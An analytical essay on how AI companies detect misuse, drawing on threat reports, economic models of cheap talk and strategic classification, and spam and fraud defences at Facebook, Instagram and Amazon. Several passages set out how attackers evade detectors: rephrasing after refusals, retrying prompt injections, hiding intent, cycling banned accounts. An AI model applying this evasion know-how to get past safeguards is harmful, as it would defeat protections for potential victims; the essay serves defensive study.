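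Cases discovered in other ways show some of what a company's detectors miss. Anthropic began two of its nine influence investigations after outside tips, so it may not have noticed those operations otherwise. Police learned of Livelsberger's questions because he had already carried out his attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform, so other companies' findings also help. But a tip requires someone to have noticed something, and the people exposed by tips or attacks are not a random sample of those the detectors missed.

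Anthropic also searched by institution instead of by suspicious message, examining 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and harmful uses. This kind of search can find people whose messages would not trigger an alarm, but only if the company can already connect them to an institution it is watching.

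### The case for catching careless people

A safeguard that depends on users revealing their purpose can prevent harm even if skilled attackers avoid it. If someone asks plainly for help with a crime, the chatbot can refuse and the company can investigate. An angry person who is refused may lose interest by the next day.

Careless offenders can also do serious damage. Anthropic linked one French-speaking hacker to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. This person left passwords and the address of one of their servers exposed, but also ran a system that searched 1.8 million Android apps for login details and supplied access for several break-ins. Anthropic concludes more broadly that attacks which once needed a skilled team no longer do. If so, carelessness is a less reliable guide than it used to be to how dangerous someone is, and catching careless people becomes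 more valuable.

Hiding the purpose of a task also makes it harder for the attacker, who may get a less useful answer and must then fit the pieces together alone. A safeguard that forces people to conceal their plans can therefore slow them down even if it doesn't detect them.

These are good reasons to keep such safeguards, but the threat reports can't show what share of offenders are careless. The number of people stopped also doesn't show how much harm remains. A fraud team could catch 60 of 100 scammers and still prevent less than half of the losses if the other 40 cause most of them.

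### Biological misuse

There is much less evidence about biology. Anthropic's September report describes five cases of research that could support weapons development. The company knew of no earlier disclosure of this kind by a private firm, and the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* also treated it as the industry's first. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm. Five cases without a confirmed attacker can't show whether people planning a biological attack tend to be careless.

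Someone can disclose the science while hiding other things, such as their location. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application described work that could make the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, more dangerous. It appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This prompted an investigation, which found that the request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists. The platform disguised their location and used a service that kept no record of their conversations. Without the details in the application, Anthropic would have had much less evidence to investigate.

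In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins for a national programme told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this project through by design, because it is meant to keep novices from building known weapons capable of mass casualties. The researcher presented the work largely as a search for treatments, and a real one could look the same.

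Anthropic argues that users who are openly malicious are often unsophisticated, since more capable ones can point to the peaceful uses of the same research. Some users may have nothing to hide because they don't know what their work is for. The company gives the example of Biopreparat, the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science. Such a researcher using a chatbot today could answer every question about the purpose of the work sincerely and still be mistaken, so a safeguard should not rely on those answers.

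Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's interpretation of these cases. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and many details of the research, partly to protect the scientists. The National (2026) quoted a critic on X who complained that Anthropic's statements "cannot be verified".

The argument about careless offenders partly applies to biology. A novice who wants to make a known weapon needs a lot of help, and has to name the weapon or describe something recognisable to get it. A classifier can block that request whatever reason the novice gives. But a biological attack takes long and difficult laboratory work, so it probably deters impulsive people more than fraud or online harassment does. Those who persist have time to learn what a chatbot refuses. Some may still be careless about what they type, as the French-speaking hacker was about passwords. But a company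 would take a large risk by counting on that, because missing even one competent biological attacker would be intolerable, unlike missing one scammer in ten.

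## Why does a detector that works on cooperative users fail on people avoiding it?

Most detectors learn from examples of past writing, so they work only while the people they are meant to detect keep writing in much the same way. A person in distress has little reason to change how they write, but an attacker has a strong one, because he loses the chatbot's help each time the detector catches him. Economists and computer scientists have built models of what such an attacker will do.

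### What a costless statement can convey

An intruder can easily claim that a hospital hired him to test its login software. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk* because it affects people's payoffs only through the listener's response.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who doesn't. If an able Sally would be bored in the easy job and a less able Sally would be miserable in the hard one, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. But if the hard job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the employer will learn nothing from the claim. Sobel (2007), in lecture notes also titled *Cheap Talk*, explains that such talk can be informative only if speakers who know different things want different responses,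 and speaker and listener have some interest in common.

The intruder's claim fails the first condition because a real security tester and an intruder both want the exploit, so both will say that the hospital hired them. A student who wants comfort and a nurse who wants to know the safe limit for a painkiller want different answers, and each is most likely to get the one she wants by describing herself truthfully. But if the student wants to know how many tablets would kill her, she has the same reason to lie as the intruder, and may say that she is a nurse.

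Many people fall between these extremes, because they want nearly the response that the listener would choose for them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed this case in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In the standard version, set out in a survey of the field by Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), the speaker knows a number *t* between 0 and 1 and the listener chooses a response *a*. The listener wants *a* to equal *t*, while the speaker wants it to equal *t* + *b*, where *b* is the speaker's bias. The listener's payoff is −(*t* − *a*)² and the speaker's is −(*t* + *b* − *a*)². Both know *b*, and both know that every value of *t* is equally likely.

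Let *t* be the amount of care a distressed user needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the chatbot aims to give *t*, but shame makes her want 0.1 less. The chatbot can't rely on an exact report because she would always understate her need. The most she can credibly convey is whether *t* is above or below 0.7. The chatbot's best response is 0.35 if she says "below" and 0.85 if she says "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. A user at exactly 0.7 wants 0.6, which is equally far from both responses, so she has no reason to prefer either answer. All other users do best by truthfully reporting which side of the cutoff they are on. If the bias is 0.25 instead of 0.1, the cutoff moves to the end of the scale and she can't credibly convey anything about her need.

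A little shame therefore makes a user's disclosures vaguer but doesn't stop them. An attacker's bias is different because he wants the response that suits a harmless user no matter how dangerous he is, so the theory predicts that his description of himself will be uninformative.

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) found that speakers in experiments conveyed less when their interests diverged from the listener's, as Crawford and Sobel predicted, but still revealed more than the theory allows. That may be part of why the Iranian propagandists told Claude where they worked.

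A listener who can check a claim is harder to deceive. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A chatbot that sees only text can't check a user's claims with an outside source, such as a hospital.

### The cost of changing a signal

Detectors can also use evidence other than what people say about themselves, such as the code they paste or the order of their requests. Changing these things usually costs something. Let *x* be what a person would write or do if there were no detector, *x′* an altered version that the detector lets through, *c*(*x*, *x′*) the cost of the change and *G* the gain from the better verdict. The person makes the change if

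*c*(*x*, *x′*) < *G*.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assumes that spammers alter an email when the gain exceeds the cost. A spammer will disguise an email, but not so heavily that it no longer sells the product. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applies the same rule to anyone who wants a good verdict. It scores acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, and people alter their features when this costs less than 2. For example, if a school selects pupils partly by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

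The rule helps predict which signals will remain when people try to avoid detection. The intruder loses almost nothing by deleting the hospital's name from his request, but he can't delete the request for a working exploit without giving up what he came for. Hardt and colleagues made the same distinction when they tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. The student would gain little by hiding her distress, and she would give up the comfort she wanted.

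Dalvi and colleagues measured how much simple changes to spam can weaken a filter, using 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary filter caught 80% of the spam, missing 94 emails, and wrongly flagged two legitimate ones. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 harmless words to each email, the filter missed all 481, and its false alarms stayed at two. When the spammer could only replace words with synonyms, the filter missed 408.

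They also built a filter designed to account for the disguise. For each email, it estimated the likelihood that a spammer had altered another message to produce it. It missed 93 of the emails with added words and raised no false alarms. So a detector can recover from evasion, at least when its designer knows which changes the evader can make and how hard each one is to make. When the spammer used synonyms instead, the new filter still missed 164 emails.

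The recovery may not last either. In a repeated version of the game, the spammer and the filter never reached a stable state. Words that disguised spam in one round became suspicious in the next, so the spammer dropped them. They then looked innocent again and became useful for disguising spam. Facebook and Google have had similar contests with real spammers and fraudsters.

Finding the best detector in advance is difficult even in theory. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for cases like the books, where a person pays only the difference in price between where they start and where they end up. They also proved that, without such restrictions on how the expense or effort of a change is calculated, even getting close to the best detector is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on large problems. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends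 this result to finding a detector that is merely better than those similar to it. A chatbot's designer also doesn't know how much effort evasion takes, because there are countless ways to reword a request and some take seconds.

### Who knows the detector?

In both models, the evader knows a lot. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's costs and gains, and that the spammer also knows the filter but thinks its designer isn't expecting him. Hardt and colleagues assume that the designer publishes the detector and that people then respond to it, knowing also the truth it is meant to predict and the cost of every change.

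AI companies don't publish their detectors in this way. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called perfect knowledge an unrealistic assumption, but showed that an attacker could learn enough about some simple spam filters to get past them. A chatbot reveals similar information whenever it refuses one version of a request and answers another. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes how a fraudster with many stolen cards could test a bank's detector this way, accepting that it will block some of them. The paper also notes that banks compare each payment with the account's past use, which limits what the fraudster can do with each card.

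Hardt and colleagues argued that secrecy is a weak defence because details leak and outsiders can learn from the verdicts. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked whether secrecy could make a detector worse. In their model, people estimate the hidden rule from what happened to others and adapt to that estimate. The *price of opacity* is the detector's error rate when people respond to their estimate, minus its error rate when they respond to the published rule. If the difference is positive, the designer would have done better to publish. Using data on loan requests, they found that the difference could be large. People tend to change just enough to pass the threshold they estimate, so a small mistake in the estimate can change the verdict for many of them.

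This result probably applies only partly to misuse detection. In the loan example, much of the harm falls on creditworthy applicants who are refused because they adapted to the wrong rule. Most harmless chatbot users don't adapt at all, and the company wants attackers to misjudge the rule. Secrecy can still slow attackers down and make some of their attempts fail, but it is a poor basis for a safeguard if they can fail without penalty and learn something each time.

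### What evasion does to the numbers

Suppose a company wants to find 1,000 of its chatbot's 1,000,000 users. Its detector flags 80% of them, or 800 people, and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, or 9,990 people. If nine in ten of those 800 learn which signal triggers the detector and stop giving it, the detector finds only 80 of the people the company wants, while still wrongly flagging 9,990 others.

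| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 800 | 80 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Recall | 80% | 8% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The false alarms don't change because the innocent users have not changed. They have no idea that they resemble anyone, and go on writing their novels and testing their networks as before. Reviewers used to find one real case in every 13 or 14 alarms, and now find one in about 126. In general, if a share *e* of the people the detector would have caught evade it, the earlier formula for precision becomes

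(1 − *e*)*rb* / ((1 − *e*)*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

where *b*, *r* and *f* are the base rate, the original recall and the false alarm rate, as before.

The starting figures are fairly close to those of real safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99% of safe ones. SecureBio counted prompts rather than users. The best models in its test refused more than 90% of the high-risk prompts.

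The company could easily overlook the collapse. Total alarms fall by less than 7%, from 10,790 to 10,070. If the company retests the detector on its old examples, recall is still 80%, since those examples still contain the signal. Only the number of confirmed cases drops sharply, to 80, but the detector would also have found 80 if 900 of the 1,000 people had given up their plans. The company therefore can't tell from its alarms whether it has deterred most offenders or stopped detecting them.

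Retraining the detector on confirmed cases could make the problem worse. The 80 people it still catches are those who didn't bother to hide, so learning from them makes it better at finding careless people. The company could instead lower the threshold for an alarm, which would catch some of the others but also wrongly accuse more users.

People in distress who never mention suicide also lower the detector's recall, as the clinical studies showed, but they do so from the first day. Unless the detector makes people more reticent, its recall should stay roughly where it started, and an improvement the company measures this month should still be there next month.

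### Averages and repeated attempts

If a safeguard misses 200 of 1,000 people in crisis and a better version misses 100, the company reaches another 100 people. The improvement is worth making even though many are still missed, because failing one person doesn't undo the help given to another. An average is a sensible measure of this kind of progress. For example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of the outputs of GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model from earlier in 2026, would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 outputs per million that violate the policy.

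An attacker needs only one answer and can ignore the refusals. If a safeguard stops each attempt with probability *d*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − *d*<sup>*n*</sup>.

If a detector catches 80% of attempts, a single attempt has a 20% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one gets through rises to 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. Raising the detection rate to 99% helps a lot against someone who tries once or twice, but someone who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

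Attempts usually differ in how likely they are to work. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − ∏(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*), where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that attempt *i* gets the harmful answer and ∏ means multiplying the terms together. Suppose there are ten ways to phrase a request, nine of which work 1% of the time and one 50%. Someone who tries each once has a 54% chance of success. Without the 50% phrasing, the chance would be less than 9%. If the company instead halved the success rate of the other nine, the chance would only fall to 52%.

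A test can miss such a weak spot because evaluations use hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model answers billions a day. Jones and colleagues found they could predict the worst cases from how the highest success rates grew as they added queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. But their simulated attackers did not learn from refusals, so a real attacker might find the weak spot sooner.

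Experiments on *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page, show how the chance of a successful attack grows with repeated attempts. The attacker is usually not the user, but the same arithmetic applies. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often very strong attacks succeeded against an older Anthropic model. The last column below shows what the simple formula predicts from the single-attempt result.

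| Attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts helped the attackers a lot, but less than the formula predicts. Some tasks were probably easy to attack, while almost every attack on others failed. If so, the hundredth failure on one of the harder tasks adds little information beyond the tenth.

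The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that attacks on the next version, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt when the model was operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. This is good evidence of a stronger defence, but an attack that works 1% of the time would also fail 200 times in a row in about one test out of eight. An attacker may also use a method that nobody has tested. Willison (2026), a software developer, made this point about a system that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and advised against relying on such a defence where an attack could do irreversible damage.

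### When retrying does not pay

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that a failure costs nothing. Suppose instead that the company can link a person's attempts, and that a share *q* of those it detects lead to his arrest or to a ban he can't get round. If he keeps trying until he succeeds or is stopped, his chance of success is

(1 − *d*) / ((1 − *d*) + *dq*).

If the detector catches 80% of attempts but detection never stops the attacker for good (*q* = 0), he eventually succeeds. If one detection in ten stops him for good, his chance of success falls to 71%, and if half do, it falls to 33%. If every detection stops him, his chance is 20% however many attempts he planned, because he can't try again after being detected.

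Repetition can even favour the defender. If an attacker needs help with ten separate steps, and a single detection ends his project, a company that detects each step 20% of the time will stop him about 89% of the time. The same weak detector would be almost useless against someone who needed one answer and could start again after each refusal.

Penalties may also deter people from trying. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds inspections to the model of Hardt and colleagues. A false claim is no longer worth making once the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught at least equals the advantage of lying. In the paper's example, a loan applicant can overstate her assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a real qualification at a cost of 0.6, so lying saves her 0.4. If she would lose 2 by being caught, the lender needs to catch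 only one lie in five to cancel that saving.

Such a low detection rate is enough to deter the applicant because she knows the inspection policy and has a lot to lose. If she lost only 0.3 by being caught, even certain detection would not deter her. Someone planning an attack through an anonymous account may have only the account to lose.

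## What happened when spammers and fraudsters adapted to detection?

Companies that fight spam and payment fraud have dealt with evasion for much longer than AI companies, and several have published accounts of it. Attackers got round many of their detectors, sometimes within hours. Defences lasted longer when they relied on signals that were hard for attackers to change, or when attackers couldn't tell that their attempts had failed. A chatbot company can copy some of these methods, but others depend on information it doesn't have.

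### Facebook's cycle of attack and defence

In March 2011, Facebook's automated defences were checking 25 billion user actions a day. Stein, Chen and Mangla explained in *Facebook Immune System* (2011) that in ordinary machine learning, people often benefit when a system learns well from their behaviour. Someone searching the web, for example, wants better results and may volunteer hints. A spammer, however, "does not want the pattern to be learned" and works to hide it.

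The engineers divided the contest into four phases. During *attack*, nobody at Facebook has noticed the spam. During *detect*, Facebook has noticed it but is still preparing a response. During *defence*, the response stops the attack. During *mutate*, the attacker has realised this and is changing his methods, and then the cycle starts again. The attacker does his damage in the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the other two. In one campaign, Facebook didn't detect the attack until the eighth hour, and in the meantime the attackers used each account they stole to steal more.

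That campaign used phishing messages, which trick people into giving away their passwords. Some years earlier, phishers had sent messages with predictable subject lines from stolen accounts to hundreds of the owners' friends. Facebook filtered these by their text and volume. The phishers then added punctuation, formatting code and images, and spread the messages over more channels. Facebook responded with signals that were harder to alter, including users' spam reports and the network addresses the messages came from. The phishers then had to send messages through networks of hijacked computers to get round the address checks. Facebook eventually defeated this attack.

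A phisher can easily add a comma to a message, but needs access to another computer to change where the message comes from. Facebook's engineers therefore chose signals partly by how hard they were for an attacker to change, applying the rule from strategic classification. The advantage of these signals could wear off as phishers learned to log in to stolen accounts through relays and hijacked computers, and as malicious software on a victim's own computer sent messages from the victim's usual address.

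Stein and colleagues also put speed ahead of accuracy. They preferred responding today with a 2% false alarm rate, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to responding tomorrow with a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. If the rates apply to everyone affected, responding today wrongly flags 20 people, while responding tomorrow wrongly flags 1,000.

Some of Facebook's troublesome users were real people rather than attackers. They sent friend requests to strangers or passed on chain letters, often without realising that others saw this as spam. Explaining the site's features to them substantially improved their behaviour. Simple text matching worked well on chain letters, mainly because the people passing them on weren't trying to evade it. Similar methods gave very different results against phishers, who did try to avoid detection.

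### Visible blocks and silent removals

Blocking spam protects people but also shows the spammer what the detector can recognise. For this reason, Facebook sometimes hid its response. It let a suspected phisher keep seeing his own messages while hiding them from everyone else.

*Following Their Footsteps* (DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2017 experiment on Instagram that measured how much it matters to conceal enforcement. The experiment targeted services that people pay to make them look popular by automatically liking posts and following other accounts on their behalf. The researchers set daily limits based on normal activity and acted only on activity above them. For one group of accounts, Instagram blocked the excess follows immediately. For another, it allowed them and removed them a day later.

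The services noticed the blocking immediately, cut their follows to below the limit and kept testing where the limit was. They did not react to the delayed removals during the six-week test, although the removals also cancelled every follow above the limit. The researchers then extended the measures to 90% of the services' accounts. The services again did not react to a week of delayed removals, but they scaled back when blocking replaced them.

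One service took three weeks to react when Instagram blocked its likes, perhaps because it first had to write software to detect the blocking. A test that ended after two weeks would have missed this adaptation. Over the following months, all the services moved their likes to other networks, where the block did not apply. But the service that reacted late could not keep supplying unblocked likes and follows. It eventually stopped taking payments and listed everything it sold as "out of stock".

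A chatbot's refusal resembles the immediate block. The delayed response is harder to copy, because an AI company can't take back instructions that someone has already read, whereas Instagram can undo a follow. The company can still review an account quietly and ban it later, so that the user can't tell which message led to the ban. However, the user keeps access in the meantime, which may be acceptable for spam but not for help with a pathogen.

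### Finding out that attackers have adapted

The total number of alarms may barely change when attackers adapt. The usual checks for changes in payment data can also miss the adaptation if fraudsters copy legitimate customers, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

*Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems* (Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues, 2020) describes how Facebook looked for adaptation to its verification challenges, the tests that a suspected fake account must pass to regain access. Facebook first ran an A/B test, giving one group of accounts the old challenge and another the new one, and compared how many real and fake accounts passed. If the new challenge did better, Facebook made it the standard but withheld it from a small share of accounts so that the comparison could continue.

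Suppose that 20% of the accounts passing a new challenge are abusive, compared with 30% of those passing the old one. If both figures are 30% six months later, attackers have probably learned to pass the new challenge. Without a group that still gets the old challenge, Facebook couldn't easily tell this apart from a general rise in fake accounts.

Facebook ran more than 120 experiments in under a year and, by continuing the comparisons, found three cases in which attackers had adapted. Each showed up as a shift in the share of abusive accounts among those that received the new feature. Engineers then found the cause and dealt with it. Kozlov and colleagues don't describe what the attackers did in these cases. They also don't report how many features Facebook monitored this way, so readers can't estimate from the three cases how often attackers adapt.

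The comparison works only if Facebook can tell which of the accounts that passed were abusive. Specialists reviewed some of them by hand, and a model imitated the specialists' judgements once enough time had passed to see how each account behaved. An older, rule-based method was right about 86% of the accounts it flagged, but it found only 6% of the abusive accounts that had passed. The newer models found a much larger share, but the proportion of their flags that were correct changed over time.

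| Model | Date | Precision for abusive accounts | Precision for real accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | March 2018 | 65% | 76% |
| First version | June 2018 | 74% | 25% |
| Second version | July 2018 | 66% | 53% |
| Second version | September 2018 | 42% | 57% |
| Final version, retrained daily | November 2018 | 73% | 71% |
| Final version, retrained daily | May 2019 | 68% | 61% |

The researchers attribute the first version's decline to changes unrelated to their work, which stopped one important signal from separating fake accounts from real ones. They suspect the second version declined because attackers responded to better detection elsewhere at Facebook by leaving accounts inactive. The final version held up better but also declined, possibly because attackers were trying harder to make their accounts look real.

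None of these models was used to act against accounts, so attackers couldn't study their outputs. A detector can apparently get worse even if nobody is trying to defeat it, because the behaviour it learned from changes for other reasons. An AI company that tests a misuse detector only once, before release, would not notice this.

### Judging an account by its surroundings

Facebook's most durable published defence relied on information that an attacker doesn't fully control. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an account's own features from those of the people and things connected to it. A spammer can easily change how many friend requests he sends, but not how many his friends send.

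The system examines the friends, groups, photos, devices and network addresses within two steps of an account. It summarises them in more than 20,000 features per account, such as the average age of the friends' accounts. If someone uses a program to create a thousand accounts from one network address, each may look normal by itself, but the other 999 at that address reveal that it is fake.

The designers left out an account's own features. In an earlier experiment, a spam detector relied on whether a user posted links, so it flagged almost everyone who did. A spammer who discovered this could have put the web address in a photo instead.

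The first stage of training used more than 30 million accounts labelled abusive based on user reports, simpler rules or past attacks, although some of these labels were wrong. The second stage used 240,000 accounts that specialists had labelled, half of them abusive.

Over a month of measurement, abusive accounts made up an average of 3.8% of accounts on Facebook. Xu and colleagues estimate that the figure would have been 5.2% without the detection system, which means the system reduced it by 27%. Its precision stayed above 97%, even though the abusive accounts it caught were ones Facebook's other defences had already missed. In a separate test with equal numbers of abusive and real accounts, the system found half of the abusive ones at 95% precision. A conventional model based on each account's own behaviour could not reach that precision at any setting.

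Xu and colleagues saw no sign that attackers adapted during that month. Facebook had previously reported attackers adapting to new detectors within hours, but it had no such reports about this system after more than two years of use. The measurements are better evidence than the absence of reports, since successful evasion may go unnoticed. But a month is a short period, because attackers sometimes need weeks to respond, as the Instagram services did.

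The features are also difficult to fake in principle. An attacker could create a large group of fake accounts and connect them to one another, which would let him control much of the data the system uses. But a group with no links to real users would look suspicious, and linking it to real users would add data he doesn't control.

Xu and colleagues warn that small A/B tests can make a new defence look better than it is. If the defence affects few of an attacker's accounts, he has no reason to change his methods until Facebook launches it for everyone. The Instagram services, however, reacted when blocking covered only a tenth of accounts. But they were watching for blocked actions, and an attacker who pays less attention might not notice a small test.

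### Reweighting fraud detectors

Amazon takes a different approach to fraudulent orders. It has several detectors and changes how much it trusts each one as fraudsters change their behaviour. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that combines the detectors' scores into a single estimate of the probability that an order is fraudulent. When Amazon learns the truth about an order, the system updates the weight of each detector:

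new weight = old weight + *aK*(*z* − *y*)

Here *z* is 1 if the order was fraudulent and 0 if it was honest, *y* is the system's estimate of the probability of fraud, *K* controls how strongly the detector's weight responds to an error, and *a* gives some orders more influence than others. If *y* is 0.3 and the order was fraudulent, the error is 0.7, and detectors that gave the order a high score generally gain weight.

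The system gradually reduces the influence of old orders, because the fraud they reveal may have stopped. It also gives more influence to orders near the line between those Amazon accepts and those it investigates. Fraudsters "poke" at the system for holes, and their orders tend to collect just below that line. The influence of an order at distance *D* from the line is *βe*<sup>−*αD*</sup>, where Amazon can adjust *α* and *β*. If *α* is 5, an order at a distance of 0.2 has 37% as much influence as one on the line.

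The line itself depends on money. Let *v* be the price of an order, *m* the profit margin, *d* the share of the price that Amazon loses if it accepts a fraudulent order, *c* the cost of an investigation and *f* the cost of annoying an honest customer. Amazon should accept the order if the probability of fraud is below

(*vm* + *c* + *f*) / (*v*(*m* + *d*) + *f*).

Suppose Amazon's margin is 10%, a fraudulent order loses the other 90%, an investigation costs $5 and annoying a customer costs $20. Amazon should then investigate a $50 order only if the probability of fraud is at least 43%, but should investigate a $500 order if the probability is at least about 14%.

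Amazon uses FraudFox, and a graph of its losses shows a reduction after FraudFox was introduced, but the graph gives no numbers. In the published test of how well FraudFox adapts, Butler and colleagues simulated one good detector and one nearly useless one, then swapped their performance. Errors jumped at first, but FraudFox recovered, and did so faster when it was set to forget old data. Errors stayed high when the detectors' weights were fixed. Adapting to a single swap is easier than adapting to a fraudster who responds to every adjustment.

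FraudFox can learn only after Amazon finds out which orders were fraudulent. Companies often discover payment fraud through a chargeback, when a cardholder disputes a payment and the bank reverses it. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who work on fraud at the payments company Ant International, report in *TRIDENT-Seq* that chargebacks can arrive months later.

Fraudsters can do a lot of damage before detectors adapt to a new attack. *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested detectors on nine weeks of payments from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. In the eighth week, a single burst accounted for 206 of the 235 confirmed frauds. A conventional detector missed much of it, and periodic retraining raised recall by only 9 percentage points because the latest training data came from before the burst. A language model that compared each payment with the customer's recent history did 38 points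 better than the conventional detector, without having seen labelled examples of the attack. But on a group of high-value frauds, it did 16 points worse. It did better on both only after the researchers added rules checked against confirmed outcomes.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI misuse

Fraud teams' experience applies best to AI misuse that resembles a business. Someone who uses a chatbot to run scams or break into companies for money needs many answers over a long period, and may give up if the work stops making money. Catching a fake account early reduces what its owner can earn from it, so Stein and colleagues could aim to make attacks unprofitable without catching every attacker. An AI company can use the same approach against scammers. But a person planning a biological attack may not care about profit and may need only a few answers.

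A fast response is also less useful against a deliberate attacker. Facebook could let a phishing campaign run for eight hours and still prevent most of the damage. But if a chatbot gives an attacker the one answer he was missing, he still has it when he is detected an hour later, though detecting him may help the police.

The size of the possible loss also makes Amazon's method of setting a threshold hard to apply. Suppose that letting a biological attacker through would cost $1 billion, and that investigating an honest user costs $100 in total. By the same reasoning, the company should investigate anyone whose chance of being an attacker is above one in ten million. No detector can estimate such small probabilities reliably, especially without confirmed attackers to train on.

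Fraud teams have confirmed cases because people report spam and cardholders dispute payments they didn't make. The intended victims of a biological attack can't report the attacker's conversation with a chatbot because they don't know it happened. None of Anthropic's five published biology cases included a confirmed attacker.

Newer methods need fewer confirmed cases, but they still need some. Han and colleagues first trained a model on millions of unlabelled payment histories. After further training on 76 of a digital wallet business's 732 confirmed bad payments, it did better than a model trained from scratch on all 732. An AI company could similarly use its huge number of unlabelled conversations to teach a model what normal use looks like. But unusual conversations about biology come mostly from scientists and students, and without confirmed attackers the company can't check whether the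 model distinguishes them from dangerous users.

Blocking makes the shortage worse. Tan and colleagues point out that a company that blocks a payment never learns whether it was fraudulent, so it has to estimate this from similar payments that it allowed. Facebook sometimes lets a random sample of suspicious accounts keep operating so that it can see whether they turn out to be abusive. Xu and colleagues note that Facebook doesn't do this for every type of abuse because it can allow harm. An AI company could perhaps do it for suspected spammers, but it could not responsibly help a suspected attacker with a pathogen to find out what he does with that help.

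A chatbot company also lacks Facebook's best source of evidence, the connections between users. Facebook's *Detecting fake accounts on social networks with SybilEdge* (2020) explains that fake accounts on a social network must connect with real users before they can do much harm, and those connections help to expose them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less effective on accounts with few connections, but such accounts also have less impact on Facebook. A chatbot user who connects with no one can be as dangerous as any other. The company can still compare devices, network addresses and payment details across accounts, but these are a small part of what Facebook's system examines.

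A fraudster can learn from thousands of attempts, but a biological attacker has fewer chances to study the detector if he needs only a few answers and fears that each suspicious question may lead to an investigation. Lunghi and colleagues list several things that slow a fraudster's learning. He loses stolen cards, investigators may block a card after reviewing a payment that went through, some of the detector's signals are invisible to him, and the detector keeps changing. An AI company can create similar uncertainty by reviewing accounts after the conversation and updating its detectors often.

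A fraudster with unlimited cards largely avoids these obstacles, because he can use each card once and discard it. A chatbot account plays the same role as a card, so the attacker's disadvantage depends on how hard it is to get another account.

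## Does banning an account stop the person behind it?

A ban closes an account, but the person who used it can often open another. This is called *account cycling*, which also includes spreading activity over several accounts at once. It undermines safeguards that rely on linking a warning to the same person days later. People do return after bans, and when investigators have connected the old and new accounts, they have found many similarities between them. It is much harder to estimate how many returns go unnoticed.

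### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed a teacher's aide and five pupils at the local secondary school before killing herself, CP24 reported. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president for global policy, described that ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it then required for a police referral. It has since loosened that threshold. The account was originally flagged for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the victims' lawsuits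 cited in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

The detector had worked, but another system failed to catch Van Rootselaar's second account. That system tries to identify people who open a new account after a ban, including a ban for violent activity. OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public, and O'Leary did not explain how the name led the company to it. If a name or another personal detail matched, OpenAI already had a *linking signal* (evidence that several accounts belong to one person or group) but had not acted on it.

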